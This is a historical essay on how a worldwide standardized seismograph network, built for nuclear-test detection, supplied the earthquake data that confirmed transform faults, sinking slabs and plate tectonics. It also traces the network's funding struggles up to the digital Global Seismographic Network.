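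Ridge earthquakes had been hard to study because most are modest in size, with one of magnitude 7 only once every few years. Seismologists had published more than a thousand focal mechanisms by then, but only about thirty were for the ridges and their extensions, and a 1964 review had described almost all of those as ambiguous. Sykes could get reliable results down to about magnitude 6. He used records from the network, as well as from about 25 Canadian stations and about 20 that worked with Lamont, and read every record himself.

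Sykes relied mainly on the long-period records, although the P wave is strongest in the short-period band. For an earthquake on the East Pacific Rise in March 1963, the short-period record from Arequipa in Peru is too confused to show the first motion, while the long-period record clearly starts with a push. A magnitude 6 earthquake breaks a sizeable patch of fault. Sykes thought the patch could be treated as a single point for long waves, but probably not for waves with periods of 0.5 to 2 seconds.

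Ten of the 17 earthquakes were on fracture zones, seven in the Atlantic and three in the Pacific. In all ten, the slip was mainly sideways on a steep plane, which was evidence against the vertical movement Talwani had proposed. The slip was also in the direction Wilson predicted, opposite to the direction a simple offset required. Isacks, Oliver and Sykes (1968), in *Seismology and the New Global Tectonics*, called this a rare case in the earth sciences where "a yes-or-no answer could be supplied by data analysis".

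In eight of the ten cases, seen from either side of the fault, the other side had moved to the right. But an earthquake of May 1964, at about 35° north in the Atlantic, produced pushes where its neighbours to the south had produced pulls, and vice versa. Wilson's theory predicted this reversal because the ridge there steps in the opposite direction. The reversal mattered because some general twisting of the ocean floor might have explained the results if all ten had shown movement to the right.

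The result depends on choosing the right nodal plane. For four earthquakes near the equator, one plane ran roughly east-west and the other roughly north-south. Sykes chose the east-west planes for several reasons. The earthquakes lined up along fracture zones, and the east-west planes ran nearly parallel to those zones. In the Romanche fracture zone, for example, the sea-floor trench has a bearing of about 80 degrees, and the nodal plane has a bearing of 87. Rocks from the fracture zones also showed signs of intense shearing. The north-south planes would have meant that the crust was sliding along the ridge, but earthquakes on the crest showed no such movement.

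If seismologists had consistently mistaken the sign of the first motions, they would have got the direction of slip backwards, and evidence against Wilson's prediction would have looked like support for it. Sykes therefore pointed to three earthquakes on land, in Nevada, Alaska and California, where the slip seismologists had worked out from first motions agreed closely with evidence on the ground.

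The earthquake on the Eltanin fracture zone in the southeast Pacific is the weakest of the ten cases. It was small and remote, and its first motions fitted more than one mechanism. They matched Wilson's prediction only if Sykes assumed that the fault was steep and followed the fracture zone. Leaving this case out would hardly weaken the conclusion, because the other nine support it.

### Were the new stations responsible for the clean data?

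Fewer than 1 per cent of Sykes's readings did not fit the pattern of quadrants, compared with 15 to 20 per cent of the readings in many earlier studies. The similar figures that the National Academies gave for the network probably come from Sykes's paper. Part of the improvement came from catching reversed wires. Four stations kept disagreeing with their neighbours, so Sykes corrected for this, and the network's data centre confirmed that three of them had been recording up as down.

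But good stations did not guarantee consistent readings. William Stauder and G. A. Bollinger of Saint Louis University had already studied seven of the same earthquakes, using the network's records along with others, and between 5 and 30 per cent of their P-wave readings were inconsistent. Their results probably differed from Sykes's partly because he preferred long-period records and because one careful person made all his readings.

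Stauder and Bollinger's nodal planes were nevertheless within about 15 degrees of Sykes's for six of the seven earthquakes. The exception had a small foreshock a few seconds earlier, which had confused the first motions. The network's records gave Stauder and Bollinger much of the evidence for transform faults, but they apparently did not notice that their sideways-slipping earthquakes all lay on fracture zones and that one nodal plane followed the zone each time. Their ridge earthquakes also included no case where the offset was reversed.

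### Stretching at the ridges

Six of the other seven earthquakes showed the crust stretching roughly at right angles to the line of the ridge system. Two were on the crest of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, away from any known fracture zone, and the more distant stations all recorded pulls. This is expected if the sea floor is moving apart there.

The evidence from the continents was less precise. Africa had few stations, so the three East African mechanisms could have included almost as much sideways slip as stretching. Two of these earthquakes also came from a single swarm under Lake Kariba, a new reservoir whose weight may have set them off, so they are hardly separate evidence. The third, in Uganda in March 1966, broke the surface. One geologist measured a vertical movement of 30 to 40 cm and another reported 2 metres, but both found the eastern side lower, which agreed with Sykes's mechanism.

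The earthquake on the Macquarie Ridge showed squeezing instead. Sykes suggested that this stretch of the ridge had more in common with New Zealand than with the mid-ocean ridges.

Transform faults imply sea-floor spreading, because the slip can run in Wilson's direction only if new floor is forming at the ridge crests. But earthquakes could show only that spreading was happening in the 1960s. To argue that it had gone on long enough to open an ocean, geologists needed older evidence, such as the magnetism of the sea floor and the shapes of the continents. The Gulf of Aden is a small example with both recent and older evidence. Isacks and colleagues describe two earthquakes there in which the faults slipped as transform faults should, and if one slides Arabia back towards Africa along the fracture zones, many older geological structures on the two coasts line up.

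### Better locations and narrow belts

Testing Wilson's prediction about where earthquakes occur required accurate locations. To locate an earthquake, a seismologist has to find its latitude, longitude, depth and starting time. The seismologist guesses these values, calculates when the P wave should have reached each station, and compares the results with the recorded arrival times. The seismologist then uses the differences to improve the guess and repeats the process. Sykes told Doel that one round with 150 readings could take a whole day by hand, whereas a computer of around 1960 could do it in a couple of seconds.

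Sykes adapted a computer program by the seismologist Bruce Bolt to locate 25 to 50 earthquakes in one run. Older published locations for earthquakes in remote oceans could be wrong by several hundred kilometres, enough to hide the steps in a ridge. With his corrected locations, Sykes found large steps in the South Pacific, off the Horn of Africa and north of Iceland. Wilson used the resulting maps.

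Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Lynn R. Sykes* (2021) credits the network with the data behind this work. But by Sykes's own account, he used published arrival times covering ten or fifteen years, many of them from before the network existed, rather than the records themselves. The computer probably mattered more than the new stations for these first maps.

By 1967 Sykes had recalculated the locations of Atlantic earthquakes from 1955 to 1965. Nearly all those on each fracture zone lay between the two ridge crests, as Wilson's theory required. Some of the active belts along the ridges were less than 20 km wide, whereas small earthquakes in California were scattered over a zone more than 200 km wide.

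The National Academies estimate that the number of earthquakes routinely located and the precision of their locations each increased by a factor of three to five during the 1960s. In 1968 the seismologists Muawia Barazangi and James Dorman plotted about 29,000 earthquakes worldwide that the Coast and Geodetic Survey had located between 1961 and 1967. Most fell in narrow, continuous belts around large areas with very few earthquakes. According to plate theory, the quiet areas are plates and the belts are their edges.

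As evidence for plates, the map is partly circular because, as Isacks and colleagues acknowledge, scientists had drawn the plate boundaries partly from where earthquakes happened. A better test was whether the plates moved in the directions that the theory predicted.

### Checking the directions of the plates

Several scientists worked out the theory of plate tectonics in 1967 and 1968. They treated the Earth's outer layer, the lithosphere, as a set of rigid plates roughly 100 km thick that move over a weaker layer beneath. The geophysicist Xavier Le Pichon divided the whole surface into six plates and calculated how each was moving.

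The calculation uses a fact about spheres. Any movement of a rigid plate over the surface of a sphere is a rotation about an axis through the centre. One can represent the rotation by an arrow along this axis, with a length proportional to the speed. If the arrow ω(AB) describes how plate A moves relative to plate B, and ω(BC) how B moves relative to C, then

ω(AC) = ω(AB) + ω(BC)

Le Pichon took the speeds at the ridges from magnetic measurements and the directions from fracture zones. By adding rotations, he could predict how two plates should be moving where they meet at a trench, without having measured their motion there. Focal mechanisms provided an independent check, because an earthquake at a plate boundary shows the direction in which one plate slips past the other.

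Isacks and colleagues collected about a hundred mechanisms for shallow earthquakes around the world. More than half came from the ridge system and showed the same stretching and transform slip that Sykes had found. On the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, more than ten slip directions were parallel to one another and to the nearby fracture zones, within an uncertainty of about 20 degrees. The mechanisms from the trenches were a stronger test of Le Pichon's predictions, because he had based them on the ridges. These mechanisms also agreed closely with his predictions in a number of places, including Tonga and the Kermadec Islands in the southwest Pacific.

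"Seismology and the New Global Tectonics" compared the directions on maps, without a complicated statistical test, which Isacks, Oliver and Sykes considered unnecessary. Each earthquake had two possible slip directions, and where no fault showed which was right, they could choose the one that agreed with other earthquakes in the region. They said that they had selected mechanisms only for reliability, but admitted that they favored the theory: "Few scientific papers are completely objective and impartial; this one is not." They had looked for seismological evidence against the theory and found no serious obstacle.

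Some of the earthquake data did not fit, though. Mechanisms from south of New Zealand suggested that the axis of rotation there was about 10 degrees farther south than Le Pichon had calculated. His model also predicted that ocean floor should be sinking beneath southern Chile, where there were no deep earthquakes and hardly any shallow ones. This mismatch may have arisen because he had left out two active ridges in the eastern Pacific. Between the Mediterranean and Indonesia, earthquakes were spread over such a broad region that six plates could not describe the movement well. The theory worked best in the oceans, though even there six plates was a simplification.

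### Where the sea floor goes

If new sea floor forms at the ridges and the Earth is not growing, old floor must disappear somewhere. The likely places were the island arcs, curved chains of volcanic islands such as Tonga and the Aleutians that lie beside deep trenches. Seismologists had known since the 1920s that earthquakes beneath Japan occur along a surface that slopes down under the land. But in a 1950s survey of focal mechanisms, faults in island arcs had appeared to slip mostly sideways, which was hard to reconcile with one piece of crust sliding beneath another.

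Better records reversed that conclusion. Most shallow earthquakes in the main earthquake zone beneath the landward side of a trench turned out to be thrusts, with the ocean floor pushing down under the islands. The earlier result had come from unreliable estimates of how the faults moved, and Sykes notes that poor data and badly distributed stations can make almost any earthquake look like a sideways slip. A smaller number of earthquakes under the trench itself showed stretching, which some scientists had taken as evidence against sinking. Isacks and colleagues explained that when a thick plate bends downward, its upper surface stretches, as the outside of a bent rubber eraser does.

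The most detailed picture of a sinking plate came from instruments outside the network. Isacks and Sykes had set up stations in Fiji and Tonga to study deep earthquakes, and noticed that the Tonga records contained much more high-frequency vibration than the Fiji records. Waves travelling up the sloping earthquake zone were losing less energy than waves on other routes. Isacks and Sykes had expected the opposite. Isacks and Jack Oliver eventually concluded that the zone lay along the top of a slab of strong, cold lithosphere about 100 km thick, which descended at about 45 degrees to a depth of almost 700 km. Over much of that depth, the earthquakes within the slab occupied a layer less than about 20 km thick.

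The same paper compared three estimates of how fast the ocean floor was sinking at three island arcs, in centimetres a year:

| Island arc | From spreading at the ridges | From the sizes and numbers of past earthquakes | From the length of the sloping earthquake zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8.8 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| Tonga | 7.6 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Aleutians | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The last column assumes that each zone consists of floor that has sunk in the past 10 million years. At 8.4 cm a year, for example, 840 km of floor would sink in that time. Nobody knew whether 10 million years was the right figure, or whether it represented the time since the latest period of spreading began or the time a slab lasts before the hot rock around it absorbs it. The estimates for each arc agree to within a factor of two. This agreement is rough, but it supports the idea that trenches consume about as much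 sea floor as ridges produce.

Waves passing through the plates also provided evidence. According to the National Academies, seismologists used the network to map how efficiently certain waves cross different regions. Waves that travel well through an unbroken plate fade where there is a gap, and the results fitted the simple plate model with few exceptions. The instruments' uniform response made this comparison possible worldwide for the first time.

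### Stress inside the slabs

Unlike the shallow earthquakes, those deep inside a slab occur within a single plate, so they show how the slab is being stretched or squeezed rather than how two plates move past each other. Rock moves inward along the direction of squeezing, so stations in that direction record pulls, and outward along the direction of stretching, so stations there record pushes. Seismologists therefore usually take the middle of the pull quadrants as the direction of greatest squeezing, and the middle of the push quadrants as the direction of stretching. Both directions come out the same whichever nodal plane is the fault, so seismologists did not need to choose between the planes.

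In 1968, patchy evidence suggested that slabs beneath Tonga, Japan and the Aleutians were under compression along their length at every depth below about 100 km, while a few earthquake mechanisms from elsewhere suggested stretching. Isacks and Molnar (1971), in *Distribution of stresses in the descending lithosphere from a global survey*, assembled 204 reliable mechanisms for intermediate and deep earthquakes from nearly every region that has them. These included almost every mechanism obtainable from the network's records from 1962 through part of 1968, and a selection of older ones.

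The stresses lined up with the slabs. Below about 300 km, every slab that reached that far was being squeezed along its length. At intermediate depths, stretching predominated in regions with no deep earthquakes and in regions with a gap between the intermediate and deep ones. Isacks and Molnar concluded that slabs sink under their own weight and meet resistance below about 300 km.

A heavy rod lowered into a pond behaves in much the same way. While it hangs freely, its weight stretches it. When the lower end reaches firm mud, that end is squeezed, while the upper part may still be stretched. If the mud supports the whole weight, the entire rod is squeezed. A gap in the earthquakes might mean that the lower part of the slab has broken off, but it could also be where stretching changes to squeezing.

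The National Academies called this a key finding about what drives the plates. A slab that sinks under its own weight should pull the rest of its plate along. But first motions give only the direction of a stress, not its strength, so they could not show whether the pull was strong enough to be the main force moving the plates.

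## Would plate tectonics have been accepted without the network?

Plate tectonics would probably have been accepted without the network, and not many years later than it was. The evidence that prompted Sykes to test Wilson's theory in 1966 came from a ship. Other parts of plate tectonics rested on maps of the sea floor and on a few seismographs in Fiji and Tonga unconnected to Vela Uniform. The network's records mattered most for showing what happens where plates slide past each other or collide.

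### Magnetic stripes and sea-floor maps

The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, and lava at a ridge crest becomes magnetized in the field's direction as it cools. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge University reasoned that a spreading sea floor should therefore consist of long stripes magnetized in alternating directions. The pattern on one side of a ridge should mirror that on the other. Researchers can check this by towing a magnetometer behind a ship as it crosses the ridge.

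The idea made little headway at first. Sykes told Doel that the symmetry was hard to see in Vine and Matthews's measurements from the Indian Ocean. Le Pichon gave a seminar at Lamont attacking the idea with data from south of Iceland that later turned out to be among the most symmetrical of all. In February 1966, Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler of Lamont showed colleagues a profile that the research ship Eltanin had recorded across the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge. They had copied it onto a transparent sheet, and when they flipped the sheet over, it matched the original for about 500 km on either side of the ridge. Even Vine had doubted that his idea would lead anywhere until he saw this profile. Sykes decided overnight to drop his other work and start on focal mechanisms.

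The stripes also show how fast the floor is spreading. Geologists had dated the magnetic reversals using lava flows on land, and put the latest at about 700,000 years ago. If the matching edge of a stripe lies 35 km from the ridge crest, then on that side of the ridge

speed = 35 km ÷ 700,000 years = 5 cm a year

Maps of the sea floor were just as necessary. H. W. Menard had discovered fracture zones in the Pacific in the 1950s, and Bruce Heezen and Marie Tharp of Lamont mapped a series of them in the equatorial Atlantic. Sykes needed these maps to choose between his nodal planes. But the maps could not show which way the rock was moving. Heezen and Tharp concluded that faults had broken a continuous ridge and carried the pieces apart, an explanation that Sykes's earthquakes contradicted.

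Navies paid for much of this work. Vine and Matthews used a survey by a Royal Navy ship, HMS Owen. The US Office of Naval Research funded marine geology at Lamont and elsewhere because the Navy needed to understand the oceans for submarine warfare. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic research in the United States, ran a converted Navy cargo ship, the Eltanin, for its Antarctic programme. Wilson had also used Defense Department money for an earlier study showing that islands near the mid-ocean ridges are geologically young. Without Vela Uniform, research on plate tectonics would still have had plenty of military money.

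### The Fiji and Tonga stations

NSF also paid for the stations that led to the discovery of the sinking slab. While Sykes and Isacks were graduate students, Jack Oliver ran a seminar on deep earthquakes, a subject on which only 20 or 25 papers existed. Oliver and Isacks then decided to study such earthquakes from nearby. They chose Fiji and Tonga because deep earthquakes are more frequent there than anywhere else. The islands were also free of malaria, and working there required fewer border crossings than working in South America.

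Sykes told Doel that nobody tried to get Defense Department money for the project, because it plainly had nothing to do with nuclear testing. NSF accepted the proposal on the first try. Isacks spent 15 months in the South Pacific, where a physics teacher at a Mormon high school in Tonga agreed to swap out the records. The project used short-period Benioff seismometers, like those in the network.

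In a short 1978 account, Oliver recalled that he had suspected the deep earthquake zones differed from the surrounding rock, and had urged Isacks to look for signs of this. The signs were soon clear, but the two men puzzled over their meaning for months. One day they compared the results with Lamont's records of West Indian earthquakes, and almost at once they drew the slab on a blackboard. Because of the excitement about sea-floor spreading, they quickly saw that old sea floor had to be disappearing at island arcs.

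The network's stations were too far apart to have replaced these. Isacks and Oliver needed instruments on both sides of a single earthquake zone to compare waves that had travelled along it with waves that had not. Vela Uniform may still have helped indirectly, because it paid for much of the growth in American seismology in those years, including other research at Lamont.

### What Sykes could not have done without the records

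Sykes wrote that his study "would not have been possible without the high-quality data" from the network, the Canadian stations and the stations working with Lamont. This is believable, even though scientists are often generous in acknowledgements, because before the network a seismologist could spend years collecting the original records of a single earthquake. Lamont had the network's film copies on site, and Sykes told Doel that he could finish studying an earthquake in two or three days. He completed a dozen within about three months.

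Soviet seismologists had recently tried to answer similar questions without such records. In 1964 L. A. Misharina published focal mechanisms for 13 earthquakes on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. She took most of her data from readings that observatories had reported in bulletins, and in most cases did not examine the original records. Like Sykes, she found mostly sideways slip. But many of her readings were inconsistent, and many of her nodal planes did not line up with the fracture zones, so her results could not properly test Wilson's theory.

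A year later, Misharina and A. P. Lazareva studied 15 earthquakes along the ridge's continuation into the Arctic. They found stretching across the ridge in the Greenland Sea, as spreading requires, but squeezing in the Arctic basin and northern Siberia. The one earthquake Sykes studied off northern Siberia, by contrast, showed stretching. One earthquake is not enough to overturn the results for a whole region, but scientists could easily have taken the older data as evidence against sea-floor spreading.

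Good records were not enough either. Stauder and Bollinger, whose work had Air Force support, had the network's records and concluded from their focal mechanisms that the crust was stretching roughly at right angles to the ridge. They apparently missed the connection with the fracture zones, perhaps partly because they published their first results in 1964, before Wilson had proposed transform faults. Sykes began with Wilson's prediction and hoped to disprove it.

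Their work also suggests that somebody else would soon have made Sykes's discovery, which makes him easier to replace than the records he used. Their mechanisms were in print by 1966, and a reader with Wilson's paper and a map of the fracture zones could have seen that several of the mechanisms agreed with Wilson's theory. Sykes himself believed that if he had saved his results for a conference volume, which took almost two years to appear, another scientist would have published first.

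Sykes's results persuaded some people whom the magnetic evidence had not. He presented them in New York in late 1966, at a meeting of about 20 speakers and perhaps 50 to 75 listeners. Frank Press, a member of the Berkner panel, later told him that this was the first paper to convince him that continental drift was real. This is Sykes's own account of how his work was received, given 30 years later, so it is weak evidence for how the profession as a whole came to accept drift.

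The acknowledgements also show that several organizations shared the cost of the research. In his 1967 paper, Sykes acknowledged partial funding from Vela Uniform and a Commerce Department grant, and computer time from NASA. In their 1968 synthesis, Isacks and colleagues acknowledged the same three sources and NSF. The Pentagon programme therefore supported the analysis as well as the network.

### Where the sea floor disappears

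Magnetic stripes show where sea floor forms and how fast, but not where it goes. Before 1968 a scientist could accept spreading and still believe that the Earth was expanding, with new floor filling the gaps. Heezen favoured this idea for a time. To rule it out, scientists needed evidence that old floor was sinking at the trenches. Isacks and colleagues wrote that seismic data provided "the only geophysical information" on how plates move where they converge, and that an expanding Earth explained earthquakes far less well.

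One part of that evidence, the slab beneath Tonga, came from work NSF had paid for. The other part was focal mechanisms showing ocean floor pushing under the islands, and the older data on these were misleading. In the 1950s John Hodgson of Canada had sent observatories questionnaires asking whether the first motion of each earthquake was up or down, and about 20 per cent of the answers were inconsistent. As Sykes explained to Doel, one nodal plane of a thrust earthquake at a trench is steep and easy to find, but the other is nearly horizontal, and distant stations hardly constrain it. With a fifth of the readings wrong, a seismologist was likely to draw a second steep plane through the errors and so mistake a thrust for sideways slip.

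Japan was an exception. It had enough stations, and enough deep earthquakes beneath them, for the seismologist Hirokichi Honda to work out earthquake mechanisms that Sykes still considered sound decades later. Seismologists could therefore have given a convincing account of one or two sinking slabs without the network, but it would have been much harder to show that slabs sink at trenches around the world.

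Even with the network, questions remained. Charles Richter, who devised the first earthquake magnitude scale, sent in a response about ten weeks after the 1968 synthesis appeared. In *Comments on paper by B. Isacks, J. Oliver, and L. R. Sykes* (Richter, 1969), he said that the three had "performed a valuable service" by bringing the subject together. He thought the most significant questions concerned Japan and the Alpide belt, the mountain chain from the Mediterranean through the Himalayas to Indonesia. Both regions had also been difficult for the 1968 synthesis.

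### The Soviet comparison

The Soviet Union had a large seismograph network of its own. After an earthquake devastated Ashgabat in 1948, Soviet seismologists expanded the network and replaced its instruments with seismographs designed by D. P. Kirnos, which recorded a broad band of frequencies. The standardized Soviet network eventually had 168 stations. *USSR network of analog stations*, from the International Federation of Digital Seismograph Networks, lists more than 200 permanent stations, but that count includes every one that operated between the early twentieth century and 1991.

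Many Soviet geologists nevertheless resisted plate tectonics. *Murat Kamaletdinov and the struggle for acceptance of the thrust-nappe theory* (Farkhutdinov and colleagues, 2017) traces this resistance to the 1930s. Some geologists had found evidence in the Urals that large sheets of rock had slid horizontally over younger rock. Stalin's government treated such ideas as bourgeois. In 1938 it executed Georgiy Frederix, who had first described one of these sheets, on charges that included deliberately misinterpreting a geological cross-section.

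The ban ended after Stalin's death, but the dominant school, led by Vladimir Beloussov, continued to explain mountains mainly by vertical movements. Students learned from maps that left out large horizontal movements. In 1974 only two Soviet geological institutes had directors who accepted such movements. One of them, Murat Kamaletdinov, lost his post after 1987 when he refused to renounce his views.

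Farkhutdinov and several of his co-authors work at the university where Kamaletdinov taught, and they plainly admire him. Khain and Ryabukhin (2002), in *Russian Geology and the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, agree that opposition was serious at first and that the theory still had many opponents. But they write that Western accounts usually exaggerate the conflict and underrate the Russian contribution. Viktor Khain had himself sided with Wilson against Beloussov in a Russian popular science magazine in the 1970s, according to the Geological Society's *Viktor Efimovich Khain 1914 2009*. Beloussov never accepted the theory, and in *Plate tectonics and tectonic generalisations* he complained that scientists had accepted it rapidly and "without particular reflection or reserve".

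Both superpowers had good seismographs, but only the United States quickly embraced plate tectonics. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, because the two countries' networks, geology and politics all differed. A focal mechanism needs stations in many directions, and those inside the Soviet Union recorded an Atlantic earthquake from only one side. Soviet scientists could have bought American film copies, though Misharina's studies relied mostly on bulletins. Much of Soviet geology also concerned the interior of a continent, and plate theory worked best in the oceans.

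Beloussov's own case is more informative, because he rejected the theory despite being well placed to know the Western evidence. He chaired the international committee for the Upper Mantle Project, the research effort that Oliver and Isacks meant their Fiji and Tonga stations to contribute to.

### What would have been missing

If the United States had never built the network and the world's observatories had kept their old instruments, sea-floor spreading would almost certainly still have been accepted at about the same time. The magnetic profiles would still have appeared in 1966. From late 1968, NSF's deep-sea drilling ship would still have found that the sediment lying directly on the South Atlantic floor gets older with distance from the ridge. Plate theory would probably have followed when it did, because Le Pichon's calculations did not depend on focal mechanisms. Researchers would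 also have found the slab under Tonga.

Confirmation of transform faults would have come later. Sykes could still have used published arrival times to confirm half of Wilson's prediction, that earthquakes occur mainly between the ridge crests. The direction of slip would have been much harder to establish, because the Canadian and Lamont stations made up only about a quarter of those Sykes used, and Canada had built its network partly to help monitor a test ban. Few ridge earthquakes were large enough for older instruments to record clearly. The delay would probably have been several years, though this is a guess.

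The evidence from the trenches would have been weakened most. Scientists would have had good data from Tonga and Japan, a misleading worldwide collection of older earthquake mechanisms, and no reliable global check on Le Pichon's predictions. Most geologists might still have accepted that old seafloor sinks, because new seafloor was forming and the Earth did not seem to be growing, but they would have had to infer it from the ridges and a few well-studied arcs. Isacks and Molnar's survey of stresses inside the slabs, which drew on nearly every region with deep earthquakes, would probably have had to wait for another global network.

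## Did the scientific success pay for the network?

The scientific success brought the network a modest research grant, but not a secure budget. The Defense Department began to withdraw its money in 1967, the year Sykes published his test of transform faults. Over the next decade, seismologists around the world used the network's records more than those of any other research network, while the people running it struggled to raise the money to maintain the stations, even though they needed less than $1 million a year.

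### Ten years of temporary money

The Commerce Department was the obvious candidate to take over the funding because its Coast and Geodetic Survey still managed the stations. The Survey was by then part of the Environmental Science Services Administration (ESSA), a Commerce agency that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) replaced in 1970. Neither agency received enough money for the network, which came close to failing, according to a National Research Council panel that reviewed it in 1977.

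Several organizations then shared the cost. Some American institutions began to support the stations they hosted, and ESSA paid for 31 stations run by US agencies. NSF contributed $283,500 a year, most of it for the foreign stations. The managers also saved money by cutting back maintenance and calibration.

Responsibility for the foreign stations passed to the USGS in 1972 or 1973 (the panel's report gives both dates). The laboratory itself moved permanently to the USGS in 1974, according to *Albuquerque Seismological Laboratory Strategic Vision* (Ringler, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). NSF's annual grant also moved to the USGS and stayed at the same level. The USGS kept $184,100 of it for the foreign stations and passed $99,400 to NOAA, which still copied and distributed the records. By the end of fiscal 1976, NSF had awarded a total of about $2.5 million, roughly nine years' worth at that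 rate. US consumer prices rose by about 60 per cent over those nine years, so the same grant bought less and less.

NSF's funding is the best evidence that scientific success helped the network survive, because NSF had no responsibility for detecting explosions. The panel called NSF's support crucial, but the grant was only about a third of what the panel thought the network needed.

The USGS asked for direct funding for fiscal 1976 to give the network its own budget, but its parent department, Interior, removed the item. Interior gave the next year's request high priority and included it in the increase it was seeking, but the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews departments' requests for the President, deleted it. The panel did not say why either request was cut.

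By then, 75 per cent of the stations had gone five years without a calibration and maintenance visit, which Vela Uniform had once paid for every year. The panel was surprised that the network still worked so well, but noted that the quality of the records was beginning to decline. It considered closing the least useful stations but decided against it because each cost little to run and filled a gap in geographic coverage. Proper operation, including maintenance, some upgrading and the data service, would cost at least $860,000 a year, less than 5 per cent of what the network had cost to build.

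The panel was arguing for more money, so its warning that the network's "very survival is still threatened" calls for some caution. The network lasted almost 20 more years. The figure for missed visits is harder to dismiss, because the scientific value of the records depended on knowing how each instrument was responding.

### Fourteen agencies and no payer

The network had many users. At least 14 federal agencies depended on seismological information, according to another chapter of the panel's report, the National Academies' *Support for the Improved Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*. The chapter also lists oil, nuclear power, construction, mining and insurance among the industries that benefited from seismological research. A company planning a nuclear power station, for instance, needed to know how often strong earthquakes struck the area.

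This long list of users probably made the network harder to fund. Split evenly among 14 agencies, $860,000 comes to about $61,000 each, which any of them could have afforded. But if one agency had paid the whole bill, the other 13 would have received the same records for free, so each had a reason to wait for another to pay. This free-rider problem is common when a service is open to everyone.

Sales of film copies did not cover even the cost of the data centre, and charging users more would have undermined the open access that made the network so valuable to science. The panel hoped that companies would give universities grants to buy complete sets, which would bring the centre closer to supporting itself. Private money never replaced public funding. The Seismological Society of America's *Federal Investment in Seismology Matters* still says that "there are no comparable private funders".

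Copying and distributing the records did get permanent funding, as NOAA agreed to pay for all of it after fiscal 1977. NOAA already ran data centres for other kinds of environmental records, so the work fitted its existing role. Repairing seismographs in other countries suited the Interior Department less well, because its responsibilities lay mostly within the United States.

Neglect also damaged the network slowly. If an official refused to pay for a weather service, forecasts would suffer within days, but a seismograph could keep producing usable records for years after its last maintenance. The panel argued that collecting earthquake data was as much in the national interest as collecting weather data, and wanted a group of agencies to oversee the network together. Joint oversight would have given every user a say in how the network was run, but would not by itself have required any of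 them to fund it.

The problem did not arise in the early 1960s because the Defense Department wanted better seismology enough to pay the running costs for everyone. After the department lost interest in the network, the other users together valued it more than ever, but none of them valued it enough to take over the funding.

### How the universities got a new network

The network declined because of its technology as well as its funding. By 1977 seismologists wanted digital data to analyse on computers, and converting a photographic trace into numbers by hand was slow and inaccurate. The panel estimated that running a combined system of the old stations and several newer digital networks would cost $1.89 million a year. It also wanted to convert 50 of the old stations to digital recording. The Albuquerque laboratory built up a digital network, but Ringler and colleagues explain that its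 instruments missed many of the Earth's slowest vibrations and were only partly protected from changes in the atmosphere.

In 1984 a group of universities founded the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology (IRIS) to run equipment that few of them could afford alone. In an August 2000 funding proposal, IRIS said that 15 years earlier only about half a dozen American institutions had been able to support advanced observational work. By the time of the proposal, IRIS had 96 members.

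IRIS's plan for a Global Seismographic Network (GSN) called for about 100 digital stations, and later goals spaced them about 20 degrees (roughly 2,000 km) apart. The stations would send data in real time and record oscillations lasting from a tenth of a second to several hours. The strongest waves on a record could be a million times larger than the weakest, a range that would largely solve the old network's problem with strong earthquakes.

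IRIS's *2015 Review Global Seismographic Network* (2015) illustrates the improvement with recordings of the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011 from a station at Matsushiro, Japan. The station was less than 4 degrees from the rupture, and the first waves drove its two sensitive seismometers off the scale. A third instrument, designed for strong shaking, recorded them properly. About three hours after the earthquake began, one of the sensitive seismometers recorded surface waves that had travelled the long way round the Earth.

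IRIS, NSF and the USGS built the GSN partly from existing digital stations, including a network run by the University of California, San Diego. NSF paid for the university side and the USGS for the rest. But the largest sums for expansion came from Congress, for reasons connected with nuclear testing.

The first opportunity came in the Soviet Union, which had stayed out of the old network. In the 1980s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, got permission to install temporary seismographs there. IRIS then approached the Soviet Academy of Sciences about permanent stations, and Congress provided $29 million over six years through the Defense Department.

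As pressure grew for a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Congress gave IRIS $42.5 million from 1994 to 1996 to install GSN stations in time for the treaty's signing. That was about $14 million a year, while NSF had been providing $8 million a year for all of IRIS's core work. More than 50 GSN stations eventually became part of the treaty's official monitoring system.

| Period | Source of money | Amount | Main purpose |
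|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1993 | Congress, through the Defense Department | $29 million | Joint programme with the Soviet Union |
| 1991–1995 | NSF | $8 million a year | IRIS's core work for university research |
| 1994–1996 | Congress, through NSF | $42.5 million | Faster installation of the GSN for test-ban monitoring |
| 1996–2000 | NSF | $11.4 million a year | IRIS's core work, with nuclear monitoring added to its mission |
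| From 1998 | USGS | $3.8 million a year | Earthquake reporting and test-ban monitoring with the GSN |
| About 2010 | Additional NSF and USGS funds, including economic stimulus money | About $10 million | New digital recorders for the GSN |
| 2011 | Energy Department | $5.7 million | New seismometers for boreholes |

These amounts don't add up to the cost of the GSN, because NSF's core funding also paid for portable instruments and a data archive, and the Soviet programme included work besides permanent stations. Even so, the table shows that the GSN was justified by a mix of arguments from early on. When NSF raised IRIS's core budget in the late 1990s, it began to cite nuclear monitoring in its own requests to Congress. The USGS, which had failed to win a budget line for the old network in 1976 and 1977, got one for the GSN in 1998. It justified the money by the need to report earthquakes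 quickly and by the GSN's role in monitoring the treaty.

The monitoring argument may not be the only reason IRIS got funding. IRIS also had permanent staff in Washington, members across the country and representatives who testified before Congress, all of which the old network lacked. In its 2000 proposal, IRIS said of its other funding sources that "none of them are sustainable without the strong support from NSF". IRIS was asking NSF for money at the time, but the claim is plausible because special grants from Congress seldom cover routine costs for long.

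Paying for new equipment has been a recurring difficulty. In 2015 IRIS estimated that replacing everything at the stations would cost at least $15 million to $20 million. If the equipment lasted 10 to 15 years, replacements would cost between $1 million and $2 million a year, but neither the NSF nor the USGS operating budget allowed for this on any large scale. The managers relied instead on extra grants, which totaled more than $22 million between 2005 and 2015. They drew up a plan for new equipment after the Sumatra earthquake and tsunami of December 2004, and part of it went ahead when the government wanted projects to stimulate the economy after the 2008 financial crisis.

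The Energy Department's 2011 grant shows the drawback of this approach. It came from the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, and paid for new borehole seismometers but not for installing them. Four years later, the President's budget request included about $5 million more for the USGS to help install them.

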